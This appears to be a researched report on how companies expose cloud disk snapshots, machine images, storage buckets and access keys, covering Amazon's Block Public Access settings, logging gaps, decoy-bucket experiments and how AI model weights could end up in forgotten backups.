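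The claim about internal services is harder to reconcile with Wiz's findings, which included passwords to some of those services. Microsoft may have established that the passwords no longer worked or that other protections would have stopped a thief, but it doesn't say so in its post. Microsoft could check its own systems, so it was better placed to judge the risk, though it also had an interest in reassuring customers. Wiz had an interest in emphasising the danger because it sells software that finds exposed tokens.

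Microsoft and Wiz also disagreed about the cause. Microsoft said there was no vulnerability in SAS tokens, while Wiz considered this type of token unsafe for sharing files outside a company. Amazon's public snapshots had prompted the same dispute, but the criticism of the design is stronger here because the owner could not list the tokens. Microsoft said it was continuing to make the feature safer.

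### Later exposures of model files

AI companies have since exposed other kinds of data. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek left a database of chat histories open without a password. According to TRT World's *Trove of sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to open internet*, the database also contained software keys, and DeepSeek secured it within an hour of Wiz's warning. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that almost 3,000 unpublished files from the AI developer Anthropic were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Some described an unreleased model, but Anthropic said the exposure did not involve its AI systems. Anthropic's website software made uploaded files public unless someone chose otherwise, whereas Amazon keeps snapshots private by default.

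A search for reports from 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed case of a leading developer's unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) in publicly readable storage, snapshots or machine images. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a developer that discovered such a mistake would have little reason to announce it.

There is better evidence for less prominent models. For TrendAI's *Silent Sabotage*, Trend Micro's researchers scanned the internet for container registries, servers that store packaged software. They found 8,817 that were supposed to be private but did not require a login. The 3,579 registries they analysed in detail contained 1,453 different AI models, almost half of them in ONNX, a common format that stores the weights unencrypted. The study is undated, but Trend Micro repeated its main figures in May 2025.

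Some of the registries belonged to companies that sell AI surveillance to cities, including systems that recognise faces and detect traffic offences. About 71% of the open registries also appeared to let strangers upload files, so an attacker could have replaced a model with an altered one. The researchers inferred this from the servers' responses, without uploading anything. Another researcher had uploaded harmless files to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%), which makes the estimate credible.

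The number of models is a weaker indication of how many secrets were exposed. Companies often build products around models that anyone can download, and the study does not separate these from models the companies had trained themselves. It does not attribute any of the models to a leading developer.

Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a case that may be closer to one. In 2025 Wiz searched GitHub for credentials leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It found a token that gave access to about 1,000 of one company's private models on Hugging Face, a site for storing and sharing models. The token was in a deleted copy of a code project, so deletion had again not removed a secret.

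Wiz did not name the company, which could be a leading developer or a small start-up. A collection of 1,000 models is probably mostly experiments and variants. The models themselves were in private storage, so a check for public files would not have revealed the problem.

The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B seem to have become public in July 2024, before the model's release. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that almost 820 GB of the model's files had appeared on Hugging Face. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* gave the size as 763.84 GB and suggested that the owner of the Hugging Face page had failed to make it private in time.

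The two sizes agree if the smaller figure is in GiB. They also fit a complete copy of the model, since 405 billion weights at two bytes each would take up 810 GB. But neither source is strong, and it is unclear whether the page belonged to Meta. The early copies also revealed little, because Meta publicly released the weights on 23 July, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*.

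## What Amazon changed, and what a snapshot's owner can see

Amazon's customers, unlike Microsoft's administrators, could already list what they had made public. Since 2023 they have also been able to block public sharing for a whole account. It is harder for them to find out whether a stranger has copied a snapshot, and this was still impossible for database snapshots when Mitiga tried in 2022.

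### Why an encrypted snapshot cannot be public

An encrypted snapshot is useless without its key, which has its own permissions. To share an encrypted backup with a contractor, the shop's administrator has to share the snapshot with the contractor's account and allow that account to use the key. AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* lists the permissions the recipient needs. AWS doesn't let customers make encrypted snapshots public. The likely reason, though AWS doesn't give it, is that every Amazon customer would need to be able to use the key, so the encryption would protect nothing. The same rule applies to database snapshots, according to AWS's *Sharing encrypted snapshots for Amazon RDS*.

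Encryption also helps when an administrator shares a snapshot with the wrong account. If he mistypes a contractor's account number, the stranger who receives the snapshot can't open it unless the administrator also shares the key with that account. AWS doesn't let owners share disk snapshots encrypted with the default key it manages for each account, so an owner who wants to share an encrypted disk snapshot must use a key of their own.

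Amazon does not encrypt new volumes by default, according to AWS's *How do I turn on automatic encryption for new Amazon EBS volumes*. Customers can turn on automatic encryption for free, one region at a time. Amazon then encrypts every new volume and every new snapshot copy in that region.

AWS's *Enable Amazon EBS encryption by default* adds that the change has no effect on existing volumes or snapshots. If the shop's server has been running on an unencrypted volume since 2018, its nightly snapshots presumably stay unencrypted, and the administrator could still make one public by mistake. To fix this, he can copy a snapshot (Amazon will now encrypt the copy), build a new volume from the copy and move the server to that volume. The old snapshots remain unencrypted until he deletes them. The shop's order database needs separate attention because the setting doesn't apply to RDS, which manages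 its own encryption.

### Block Public Access for images

For years, companies had to check each machine image's settings by hand or with a script to be sure none were public. In September 2023 Amazon introduced Block Public Access, a setting that stops an account from sharing images publicly. It was off by default, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports Block Public Access for Amazon Machine Images* (2023).

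Within weeks, on 20 October, Amazon turned the setting on for all new accounts and for existing accounts that had not owned a public image since 15 July (AWS, *AMI Block Public Access now enabled for all new accounts*, 2023).

AWS's *Understand block public access for AMIs* still lists these defaults. If an account had a public image on or after 15 July 2023, the setting is off unless the owner turns it on, even if the owner has since made every image private. The exemption avoided disrupting software vendors, but it also left the setting off for customers who had already published an image by mistake. Every image on CloudQuarry's later list must have come from an account that Amazon had exempted or one whose owner had switched the setting off.

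For images, the setting also has only one mode, which AWS's *EnableImageBlockPublicAccess* calls "block-new-sharing". It blocks new public sharing but leaves existing public images public, so an owner who wants to withdraw an old image has to find it and make it private.

### Block Public Access for disk snapshots

AWS launched the equivalent setting for disk snapshots on 9 November 2023, with two modes (AWS, 2023). "Block new sharing" works like the setting for images. "Block all sharing" also stops other customers from listing or opening snapshots that are already public. Both modes are free and take effect within minutes.

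At launch the setting was off for every account, including new ones. It is probably still off by default, though the current documentation doesn't confirm this. AWS's *Block public access for Amazon EBS snapshots* gives no default, whereas the page about images has a table of defaults. An example in AWS's *View the block public access setting for Amazon EBS snapshots* covers several regions and shows "unblocked" in all of them, which is consistent with the setting being off by default but doesn't prove it. Amazon doesn't appear to have announced a change since the launch, so a customer should assume that the setting is off and check.

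There seems to be little reason for backups to have a weaker default than images, since people more often mean to publish images. Amazon could have exempted existing publishers, as it did for images, and judging by Duo's census, there would have been far fewer of them.

### What the settings leave open

Both settings apply to one region at a time. McCarthy listed snapshots in 28 regions, so an account that used all of them would have 56 settings to change, and a company with 100 such accounts would have 5,600. A company can script the changes, but it has to remember to include accounts and regions it no longer uses, which are likely places for a forgotten backup.

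A backup that is already public stays public under "block new sharing". Choosing "block all sharing" hides the backup but leaves its own permission set to "public". Suppose the shop's administrator made a backup public in 2021 and switched on "block all sharing" in 2024. If a colleague switches the setting off two years later to publish test data, or changes it to "block new sharing", the 2021 backup becomes public again. AWS warns customers about this, but the colleague may not know the backup exists and would have no reason to look for it when publishing test data.

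The administrator can fix this by making each old snapshot private while the setting is hiding it. He has to find them by checking the permissions of his own snapshots. Hidden snapshots are not on Amazon's public list, so searching it for the company's account number, as Carnal0wnage's program does, won't find them.

A company that blocks only public snapshots can still publish the same disk as a public image. AWS notes that anyone with access to a public image can create volumes from the snapshots behind it. The CloudQuarry researchers usually had to start a server from the image instead, but they got the same data.

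Neither setting covers RDS databases or stops an owner from sharing a snapshot with named accounts, which limits their use against an intruder. Datadog's *Stealing an EBS snapshot by creating a snapshot and sharing it* describes an attacker who shares a snapshot either publicly or with their own account. Block Public Access prevents only public sharing, and the attacker may prefer to share with one account anyway because nobody else can then see the snapshot.

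### Setting a rule for the whole company

Since December 2024, a company has been able to lock these settings for all its accounts at once. *Amazon Web Services announces declarative policies* (AWS, 2024) describes rules that a company writes once and applies through AWS Organizations, the service that groups its accounts. One policy can block public snapshots and images in every region, and new accounts inherit it. An account's own administrator can't change the setting while the policy applies. In the example above, the colleague would have had to ask whoever manages the policy before publishing his test data, and that person might have asked about old snapshots first.

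Amazon also provides a report on how the settings differ between accounts. In the example in AWS's *EC2 policies*, all the accounts have the same image setting, but one has a different snapshot setting. The report is useful before a company imposes a policy, because an account with a different setting may be publishing snapshots on purpose.

Companies that use Control Tower, Amazon's service for managing many accounts, can switch on a ready-made policy that selects "block all sharing". According to AWS's *Disallow all public sharing of Amazon EBS snapshots*, policies lower in the organisation can override it. A department that publishes datasets can therefore have an exception, but the company has to check who can make one.

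A policy reaches only the accounts that belong to the organisation, so it misses shadow IT, and so does the report.

### What reaches the owner's log

CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in a customer's account, is on from the day the account opens. Amazon treats three actions on an exposed disk snapshot differently from one another: the owner's account making it public, another account copying it or building a volume from it, and another account reading its blocks directly.

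| Action | Entry in the owner's CloudTrail log |
|---|---|
| Someone in the owner's account makes the snapshot public | ModifySnapshotAttribute |
| Another account copies the snapshot | SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated |
| Another account creates a volume from the snapshot | SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated |
| Another account reads the snapshot's blocks directly | None |

Making a snapshot public leaves a clear record in the log. Datadog recommends watching for the ModifySnapshotAttribute event, whose details show whom the owner has shared the snapshot with. If Block Public Access stops the attempt, the log contains an error instead, which may be the first sign of an intruder.

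AWS keeps a free history of actions such as making a snapshot public, but only for 90 days in each region. To keep entries longer, the customer must set up a "trail", which saves them to storage the customer pays for. If a snapshot was made public a year ago and its owner had no trail, the owner can see that it is public, but not when that happened or who did it.

The entry is also useful only if somebody looks at it. Amazon EventBridge, a service that can send alerts about activity in an account, has an event called "shareSnapshot", but according to AWS's *Amazon EventBridge events for Amazon EBS*, the event goes only to an account that receives a privately shared snapshot. Making a snapshot public does not trigger it, so it cannot warn the owner. *AWS EC2 EBS Snapshot Shared or Made Public*, a guide from Elastic, which sells security software, recommends monitoring the CloudTrail entry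 and turning on a regular check for public snapshots in AWS Config, Amazon's service for auditing settings. The regular check also finds snapshots that became public before monitoring began.

Sources disagree on whether a public snapshot's owner can see that someone has copied it or created a volume from it. AWS says customers can use CloudTrail to see whether someone has done either with "a snapshot that you have shared with others", but doesn't specify whether this includes public snapshots. It probably does, because the same page describes public sharing as one of the two ways to share a snapshot.

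In early 2020, however, Bishop Fox wrote that there was "no good way to know" whether somebody had read a public snapshot. In a 2022 interview with Maor of Mitiga, VentureBeat reported that Amazon had by then addressed the misuse of public disk snapshots in its CloudTrail logging, which suggests the opposite. Amazon may have added the log entries in between. Bishop Fox may also have overlooked them or considered them inadequate, since an entry shows that someone copied a snapshot but not what they read in it. AWS's page does not say when the entries were introduced.

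A company can test, at almost no cost, whether its log shows another account using its public snapshot. It can publish a snapshot of an empty disk, use an unrelated account to copy the snapshot and create a volume from it, and then check the first account's log. The same test could cover public images. Starting a server from an image also creates a disk from the image's snapshot, but AWS doesn't say whether the owner's log records this.

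When another account copies a shared snapshot, the entry AWS documents for the owner's log is SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated. Elastic advises owners to look for CopySnapshot after an unauthorised share, but that is the command a customer uses to copy a snapshot, so a stranger's use of it would normally appear in the stranger's log.

CloudTrail originally did not record reads made through Amazon's direct interface to a snapshot's blocks. In July 2021, AWS let customers log these reads, but only those made by users in their own account (AWS, 2021). If an owner shares a snapshot with another account, the owner does not receive the log entries when that account reads it. Logging is optional and costs extra, and the reads never appear in CloudTrail's free 90-day history.

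This matters less for public snapshots because the interface doesn't support them. To read one, a stranger has to copy it or create a volume from it, and both actions should leave an entry if AWS's description covers public snapshots. The stranger can then read the copy in their own account as often as they like without the owner seeing.

The logging gap is more serious for snapshots shared with named accounts, because their owners may know less about how they are used than the owners of public snapshots do. If a shop shares an unencrypted backup with a contractor, the contractor can read every block without leaving a trace in the shop's log.

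Databases had the weakest logging. Maor said Mitiga's investigators were disappointed that they couldn't tell from the logs whether a third party had accessed a public RDS snapshot. They raised this with Amazon, which created a feature request.

Even for disks, an empty log doesn't prove that nobody copied the snapshot. If the snapshot was public for a year and the log covers 90 days, a thief could have copied it in any of the other nine months. Bishop Fox's advice to treat everything on an exposed disk as public is still right unless the owner has a complete log for the whole time the snapshot was public and has confirmed that Amazon records copies of public snapshots.

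### Who is responsible

Amazon mainly argues that snapshots are private by default and that owners choose to make them public. It also warns database customers in *Sharing a DB snapshot*, "Do not share any manual DB snapshots that contain private information as Public." Customers also have tools for finding public snapshots, including two from Amazon that Maor recommended.

The researchers mostly accept this but object to how easily an owner can make the mistake. In AWS's instructions for sharing a disk snapshot, the administrator selects the snapshot, opens its permissions, chooses "Public" and saves. The instructions don't mention a confirmation step. The page has a warning at the top, but an administrator who already knows where the button is has no reason to read it.

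Amazon has since accepted part of this argument. It described the snapshot setting at launch as protection against "accidental or inadvertent data leakage", which implies that keeping snapshots private by default had not been enough. For images, it went further and turned the protection on for most accounts. A company that never publishes snapshots now has little excuse for leaving the setting off, since it is free and takes a few minutes to turn on. But an administrator who doesn't understand what "Public" means is unlikely to know about an optional setting that blocks it, and having the setting on by default would protect him anyway.

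The complaint about logging is stronger than the complaint about the "Public" option, because an owner can avoid choosing "Public", but only Amazon can record what another customer does with a snapshot. McCarthy and CloudQuarry also found that Amazon is often the only one who can reach an account's owner.

Google restricts who can publish an image, while Azure lets any customer publish one in its community catalogue. Azure's closest equivalent to a public disk snapshot is a temporary download link. Anyone with the link can use it, as in the Microsoft case, but strangers can't look it up in a list. The CloudQuarry searches of Azure and Google Cloud covered only images, so they don't show how often customers there expose backups.

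The drawback of Google's approach is that a university or a small software company needs approval before it can publish an image. Amazon's default for images is a reasonable compromise because anyone can still publish, but a customer who has never done so must first turn off a setting that blocks publishing.

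## What the counts can and cannot show

The studies of public snapshots and images counted different things, and some researchers did not open the ones they listed. The table omits NTEH and Dolev Farhi, who published too few figures to compare.

| Who | Date | Resource | Listed | Opened | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Bugiel and colleagues | 2010–11 | Machine images | about 10,000 (calculated) | 1,225 | 20 access keys |
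| Balduzzi and colleagues | 2010–11 | Machine images | 9,650 | 5,303 | 67 access keys |
| Duo | 2018 | Disk snapshots | 116,386 | 0 | |
| Duo | 2018 | Database snapshots | 373 | 0 | |
| Duo | 2018 | Machine images | 711,598 | 0 | |
| Bishop Fox | 2019 | Disk snapshots, one region | not published | not published | 50 disks |
| Mitiga | 2022 | Database snapshots | 2,783 | about 650 | not published |
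| CloudQuarry | 2023–24 | Machine images | 3,173,232 | up to 26,778 | 121 working access keys |
| McCarthy | 2024 | DocumentDB snapshots | 52 | 1 | 1 database |
| Tita | 2024 | Azure images | about 58,000 | up to 15,000 | 7 working Amazon keys |
| Agavriloae and Josephs | 2025 | Google Cloud images | 12,893 | 8,437 | 0 |

The last column can't be added up because one exposed disk may hold dozens of keys, while McCarthy's single database held 8.4 million user records. Only Bishop Fox and McCarthy published counts of confirmed exposures, which total 51.

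### Whether a large total means careless owners

A list of 3.2 million public images mostly reflects how many images software publishers release, so it is weak evidence of widespread carelessness. In 2018, Duo found a couple of accounts, including Ubuntu's, sharing over 100,000 images.

The growth of the list is no better a measure. The number of public images more than quadrupled between Duo's census and CloudQuarry's. Duo's percentages imply that accounts with fewer than ten images held at least 27,000 of them in 2018. After filtering, CloudQuarry had 27,858 images from accounts with up to 50 images each. The total would be at most about 33,000 if all the older images it had removed also came from small accounts. The number from small publishers therefore grew by about a fifth at most, and may have fallen. The comparison is rough because CloudQuarry had also removed marketplace images,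 but it suggests that large publishers account for nearly all the growth.

The rates found in opened images have a different problem. Researchers chose most of those images because they seemed likely to contain something. CloudQuarry found one working key for every 221 images it tried to search, but only one for every 26,000 on its list. Neither is the rate for public images in general, because nobody knows how many keys are in the images CloudQuarry left out.

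A study of container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, came closer to a general rate. For *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023) searched the main public registry for common technologies and took one image from each project they found, so a project with thousands of versions counted only once. They added a random selection of material from open private registries. Of 337,171 images, 8.5% contained private keys or other secrets, after the researchers excluded secrets meant for testing. That is far above CloudQuarry's rate, but CloudQuarry counted only Amazon keys that still worked.

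Even an exact rate for public snapshots would not show how often owners expose them, because that also depends on the number of private snapshots, which none of the studies reports. Suppose Morris's upper estimate of 1,250 exposed disks was right. One in 8,000 disk snapshots was exposed if Amazon's customers had ten million at the time, or one in 800,000 if they had a billion. The first rate would be much more worrying for a company with several thousand snapshots.

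Researchers can count private S3 buckets as well as public ones because Amazon's servers respond differently to requests for a private bucket and for one that doesn't exist. Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *Stratosphere*, used this to count both kinds on three companies' clouds. In their largest source of bucket names, a record of internet address lookups, 95,648 of 773,595 buckets (12%) were public. Across all their sources, 10.6% of public buckets held files whose names suggested sensitive data.

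Those figures still depend on which names the researchers could find. Public buckets with sensitive files or unsafe permissions were twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names, so a search limited to easy names would have missed many of them.

Amazon could calculate the rate for snapshots, and a company that monitors many customers' accounts could calculate it for those customers. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) draws on the settings of thousands of organisations but gives no figure for public snapshots. A figure from monitored accounts would probably understate the rate among all Amazon customers, because organisations that pay for monitoring are more likely to notice a public snapshot.

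### A new count in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Duo's census of disk snapshots. The closest recent equivalent is a count by the security company Aryon. Help Net Security's *ShutterGap* (2026) reports Aryon's finding that 3,731,699 short-lived Amazon resources become public each year, often for only minutes or hours.

Aryon's total, like Mitiga's monthly total, can't be compared directly with Duo's single count. It averages about 10,200 resources a day. If each were public for one hour, a single count would include only about 425.

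The article also doesn't break the total down by type. In one month of 2022, Mitiga saw 1,859 database snapshots that were public for a day or two, a rate of about 22,000 a year. If that rate still held, databases would make up less than 1% of Aryon's total, and the rest would be other types, such as disk snapshots or machine images.

Help Net Security first describes all 3.7 million resources as containing highly sensitive information, but later says this rests on "a sample test". It does not give the sample's size or how much of it held private data. Many of the resources may be harmless, as most of Mitiga's brief exposures probably were. The count supports the narrower claim that periodic checks miss many public resources. Aryon recommends rules that prevent public sharing. This is sensible for a company that never shares resources publicly, regardless of how many leaks there are.

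### Whether the owners had forgotten

It is easy to imagine that exposed snapshots belong to people who have forgotten about them. But several kinds of exposure look the same on Amazon's list:

- The owner published the snapshot by mistake. Datadog mentions a misclick or a misconfigured script as possible causes for images.
- The owner published it for convenience and meant to withdraw it soon.
- The owner published it knowingly, without thinking about everything it contained.
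- The owner has forgotten the snapshot, or forgotten that it is public.

These can overlap. For example, an administrator might publish a backup for a contractor because it is convenient, then forget to withdraw it. Some owners also publish snapshots for good reasons and remember doing so. According to Datadog's *Publicly shared RDS snapshot*, data scientists had asked for public database sharing in 2015, and TechTarget says a public disk snapshot can help people verify bugs in open-source software.

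The best-supported explanation is that owners overlooked the contents. Most publishers of machine images mean to publish them, yet researchers have repeatedly found keys inside. The error in Amazon's DocumentDB example and the disbelief of the owners NTEH contacted suggest that some owners exposed snapshots by mistake. Mitiga describes users who share a snapshot for a few minutes so that a colleague can copy it, which supports the idea that some do so for convenience. The evidence that owners forget their snapshots is mostly indirect and comes from the snapshots' age, how long they stay public and how their owners respond to warnings.

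A snapshot's age is weak evidence that its owner forgot it. The creation date doesn't show when the snapshot became public, and a university may still be using a dataset it published ten years ago. Old access keys are common even in accounts that somebody monitors. Datadog found that 30% of its customers' Amazon users with an active key had one that was over three years old, up from 20% in 2023. Owners may have forgotten some of these keys, but others probably belong to working programs that nobody wants to disturb.

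The length of an exposure is more informative. If a snapshot is public for only two hours, its owner has probably not forgotten it, although an automatic process may have withdrawn it. A snapshot that stays public for a month may have been forgotten, or it may be a dataset meant to be public. The 810 month-long exposures that Mitiga found must include both kinds, in unknown proportions.

An owner's silence after a warning seems to be the best sign of forgetting, but only if the warning arrived. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said that Amazon notifies customers whenever it becomes aware of exposed keys. Truffle Security checked 7,590 leaked keys that still worked and belonged to ordinary users rather than the account's root user. Only 929 of these users, or 12%, had the restriction Amazon applies when it detects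 a leak. Some of the others may have removed it, but Amazon may never have noticed many of those leaks, in which case the owners received no warning.

An owner can also read a warning, remember the account, and decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Truffle Security describes the typical leaked key as opening an "abandoned experiment" that costs its owner nothing.

Asking the owners would help, but no study has interviewed them systematically. CloudQuarry heard back from very few, and people who answer such messages are probably not typical. Truffle Security said it was notifying the identifiable owners of 10,260 keys before publication. It could test those keys again in a few months and ask the owners who had cancelled theirs why they hadn't done so earlier. That could reveal more about forgetting than any of the snapshot studies has, though it would still miss the owners who had forgotten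 most completely.

### What strangers took from decoy buckets

A researcher's ability to copy an exposed disk doesn't show that anyone else did. The best evidence about other visitors comes from buckets. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened to decoy buckets that the researchers set up for anyone to read.

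The researchers opened the first 112 buckets in February 2022 and left them up for six months. Some bucket names included a company, university or government agency, such as "teslaproduction". Others were names that common search tools try, or random strings of 16 characters. Each bucket contained the same nine files, including email archives, a private login key, a cryptocurrency wallet and a fake client list with social security numbers. Visitors could read the files and add their own. They couldn't delete the originals, but the researchers could see any attempts to do so.

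Someone listed the contents of the first bucket within 40 minutes, but the first successful download came after 27 days. The average time to a first download was 78 days. Over the six months, download attempts came from more than 700 internet addresses. The client list had the most downloads, with 160 from 88 addresses.

Visitors also uploaded 206 files, most of them empty. Four different files were malicious, including one designed to give an attacker control of a computer, while two contained warnings that the bucket was public.

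Buckets named after companies received visits from an average of 195 addresses each, compared with about one for buckets with random names that the researchers had not mentioned anywhere. Nobody downloaded anything from those randomly named buckets.

These visits could have come from thieves, security researchers or companies looking for customers. To tell them apart, the researchers opened another 120 buckets in October 2022, named after 60 large American companies, and kept them up for a month. The financial data inside was fake and encrypted. An unencrypted document gave the owner's email address and the username, password and address of a server that supposedly held the decryption key.

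The server was also a decoy, and nobody could log in to it. The researchers changed the password in the document every hour, so when somebody tried a password, they could tell who had downloaded the document, even if that person had switched to another internet address.

The document was downloaded from 182 addresses. Eight visitors tried to log in to the server with the details in the document. According to the document, the password needed another three digits, and three of the visitors tried all 1,000 combinations. Those three made nearly all of the more than 3,000 login attempts. The other five tried at most eight passwords each. Another visitor instead emailed the owner to warn that the bucket was public, then sent three more emails asking for a reward.

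Izhikevich and colleagues counted all eight as malicious, arguing that no motive excuses using someone else's credentials on an unknown server. But they traced one to NetSPI, a company that tests other companies' security, and that visitor tried the password without the extra digits, which could not have worked. The experiment shows that some strangers read what they download and act on it, but it doesn't show that all eight meant to steal something. About 4% of the addresses that downloaded the document led to a login attempt, and this leaves out anyone who only kept a copy.

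Amazon notified the researchers about only four of the 232 buckets in the two experiments. In an earlier test with 35 unsafe buckets, Cable and colleagues had unexpected visitors within a day, but Amazon took four months to notify the team.

### What differs for snapshots

Random names almost completely protected the decoy buckets. They would do nothing for a public snapshot, which appears on Amazon's list.

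Nearly all the visitors to the decoy buckets were anonymous and could read a file with a single request. Opening a snapshot takes more work and money, which probably discourages casual visitors but not a determined thief.

The decoys with company names may also have attracted people looking for rewards. Buckets named after companies that invite reports of security problems had about 65% more visitors than the others. A disk snapshot often shows only an account number and a vague description, so a thief may not know whose data it holds before opening it.

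The bucket results therefore can't be converted into a rate for snapshots. None of the studies in the table published decoy snapshots, though doing so would be fairly inexpensive. A researcher could put a harmless access key on a disk, publish its snapshot, and wait for someone to try the key. Even if nobody tried it, someone might have copied the disk, and the owner's log may not show whether that happened.

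Some evidence suggests that attackers value snapshots. According to ramimac's catalogue of Amazon customers' security incidents, Russian military intelligence copied snapshots from the Democratic National Committee to its own Amazon accounts in 2016. The attackers had already broken in, though, and did not find the snapshots on a public list. Mitiga's Maor told VentureBeat that his company had seen several "attacks and research" involving public disk snapshots. He didn't say how many were attacks, or whether the attackers had found snapshots that were already public or made private ones public to get data out of an account.

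### Whether the keys still work

If a thief copies an old disk, the keys on it may well be worth trying. In August 2026, 88% of the leaked Amazon keys that Truffle Security retested still worked. The company could link 817 of these 9,308 keys to businesses, and 768 of those gave full control of the business's account. It also found 130 root keys for accounts that manage all of an organisation's other accounts.

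Owners rarely seemed to replace leaked keys. In the 2,903 cases where Truffle Security could see all of a user's keys, only 14% had a newer key alongside the leaked one.

The 88% is probably too high for keys on exposed disks, because any keys that their owners had cancelled before Truffle Security found them were not in the sample. Some keys in the sample had leaked only recently, so the figure isn't the share that stays valid for a fixed number of years.

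*How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes attackers who found keys in a public bucket and had full control of the account in less than ten minutes. An owner who discovers a public snapshot should therefore cancel any keys in it before investigating.

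## What the findings suggest about forgotten copies of model weights

None of the studies of public snapshots and images reported finding model weights. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without its developer's permission, so it matters whether developers could lose them in the way other companies have lost passwords and customer records. The argument that they could depends on four claims:

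1. Weights end up on cloud disks, and backups copy those disks.
2. The searches so far would have missed weights, so their silence proves little.
3. AI developers make the same mistakes as the owners of the snapshots that researchers opened.
4. Outsiders can reach the resulting copies.

### How large the weights are

A model's size on disk is roughly its number of parameters (the individual trained numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one uses. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can also round parameters to 8 bits, which halves the model's size but may make it slightly less accurate.

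| Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 8 bits |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 100 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB |

This estimate is close to the size of real models. NVIDIA lists a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters at 15 GB, and the calculation gives 16 GB, or about 15 GiB. A copy saved for resuming training is usually several times larger because it also includes the training program's working values.

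Any model in the table would fit on one Amazon disk. Amazon raised the size limit for its general-purpose volumes from 16 to 64 TiB in September 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon EBS increases the maximum size and provisioned performance of General Purpose* (2025). At 16 bits per parameter, the old limit was enough for almost nine trillion parameters, and the new limit of about 70 TB is enough for 35 trillion.

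Some publicly exposed copies have been as large as the weights of a large model. The Cinemark database that McCarthy opened took up about 3.9 TB, as much as a model with almost two trillion parameters. CloudQuarry's list included an image with a 20 TB disk, though much of it may have been empty.

Some customers get more speed or space by striping their data, which means the server treats several disks as one and writes each file in slices across all of them. Each disk still has its own snapshot. If a company stripes a model over four disks and makes one of the snapshots public, an outsider gets only every fourth slice and can't run the model. A public machine image would be more dangerous, because a server started from it gets a copy of every disk in the image.

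AWS suggests using the larger volumes to replace a striped set with a single disk. A single disk is easier to manage, but one exposed snapshot could then contain a whole model.

### How weights reach a disk

A server can't answer requests until it has loaded the model, and its owner pays for expensive graphics processors during loading. Cloud providers therefore publish advice on loading weights faster, and some of it involves snapshots.

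In Google Cloud's *Accelerate AI/ML data loading with Hyperdisk ML*, the customer downloads Gemma 7B, one of Google's openly available models, to a new 300 GiB disk and takes a snapshot of it. Google then creates another disk from the snapshot in each of two zones (separate parts of a region). Google says that loading weights from this type of disk can be up to 11.9 times faster than downloading them from a model registry. A customer who follows these steps has four copies of the model: the first disk, the snapshot and the two new disks.

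The guide names the snapshot "my-snapshot". Another tutorial from Google Cloud names the disk "model1" and the snapshot "hdmlsnapshot". McCarthy's list of DocumentDB snapshots on ramimac.me suggests that people often keep such names. An employee who finds "my-snapshot" two years later may not know that it contains a model.

On Amazon's cloud, weights can get into a snapshot less directly. AWS's *Application Scaling and Performance* recommends putting smaller models that rarely change inside container images. It also suggests storing container images on a disk, taking a snapshot of that disk and creating new servers' disks from the snapshot, so that the servers don't have to download the images. AWS's *Reduce container startup time on Amazon EKS with Bottlerocket data volume* describes a script that does this automatically. A snapshot made this way includes any model in the container images.

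Customers can also put a model directly into a machine image, as ainoya-dev's *Optimizing Model Load Times on EC2 with Pre-loaded AMIs* describes.

For larger models, AWS mostly recommends methods that keep the weights off EBS volumes. AWS's *Storage* advises customers to keep models in shared storage, such as S3, and connect servers to it. AWS's *Accelerate model loading on Amazon EKS* describes a method in which a server reads the weights from S3 directly into the graphics processors' memory. Loading from S3 can also be faster than loading from EBS. In NVIDIA's test of its own streaming program, the 15 GB Llama model loaded from S3 in under five seconds, compared with about 14 seconds from a general-purpose EBS volume and 7.5 from a faster type.

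If a server does need its own copy of a very large model, the copy often goes on drives built into the server. EBS snapshots don't include these drives, which hold data only temporarily. In AWS re:Post's *Preloading models to high-speed local storage to accelerate LLM startup*, Amazon employees write that modern language models often exceed 900 GB (450 billion parameters at 16 bits) and describe a customer whose servers copy the model from a shared file system to built-in drives. Amazon's SageMaker HyperPod service also stores weights on built-in drives and removes them when the customer deletes the deployment, according to AWS's *Model weights caching and image caching*.

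Snapshots are therefore more likely to contain small and medium-sized models than the largest ones, even though the largest would fit.

### What a backup schedule leaves behind

Suppose the online shop wants a chatbot. An engineer creates a volume, downloads a model with 7 billion parameters and trains it further on the shop's emails with customers. After two months the shop drops the project, and the engineer deletes the server and the volume.

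The engineer may never have made a backup, but the shop's systems may have made one without his knowledge. According to AWS's *Create Amazon Data Lifecycle Manager default policies*, this backup scheduling tool has a default policy that covers all volumes without a recent backup in a region, including those that aren't attached to a server. The shop has to switch the policy on, but since April 2024 companies have been able to do so for all their accounts at once (AWS (2024)).

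The default policy deletes its snapshots after two to 14 days, so old copies shouldn't normally accumulate. AWS's *Amazon Data Lifecycle Manager default policies vs custom policies* lists two exceptions. After someone deletes a volume, the tool keeps the volume's last snapshot unless the customer has set it to delete that one too. By default, it also stops deleting snapshots if someone deletes the policy or an error stops the policy from working.

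When the engineer deletes his volume, a complete copy of the model remains until somebody deletes that too. The shop pays to store the copy, but the charge for 14 GB is easy to overlook.

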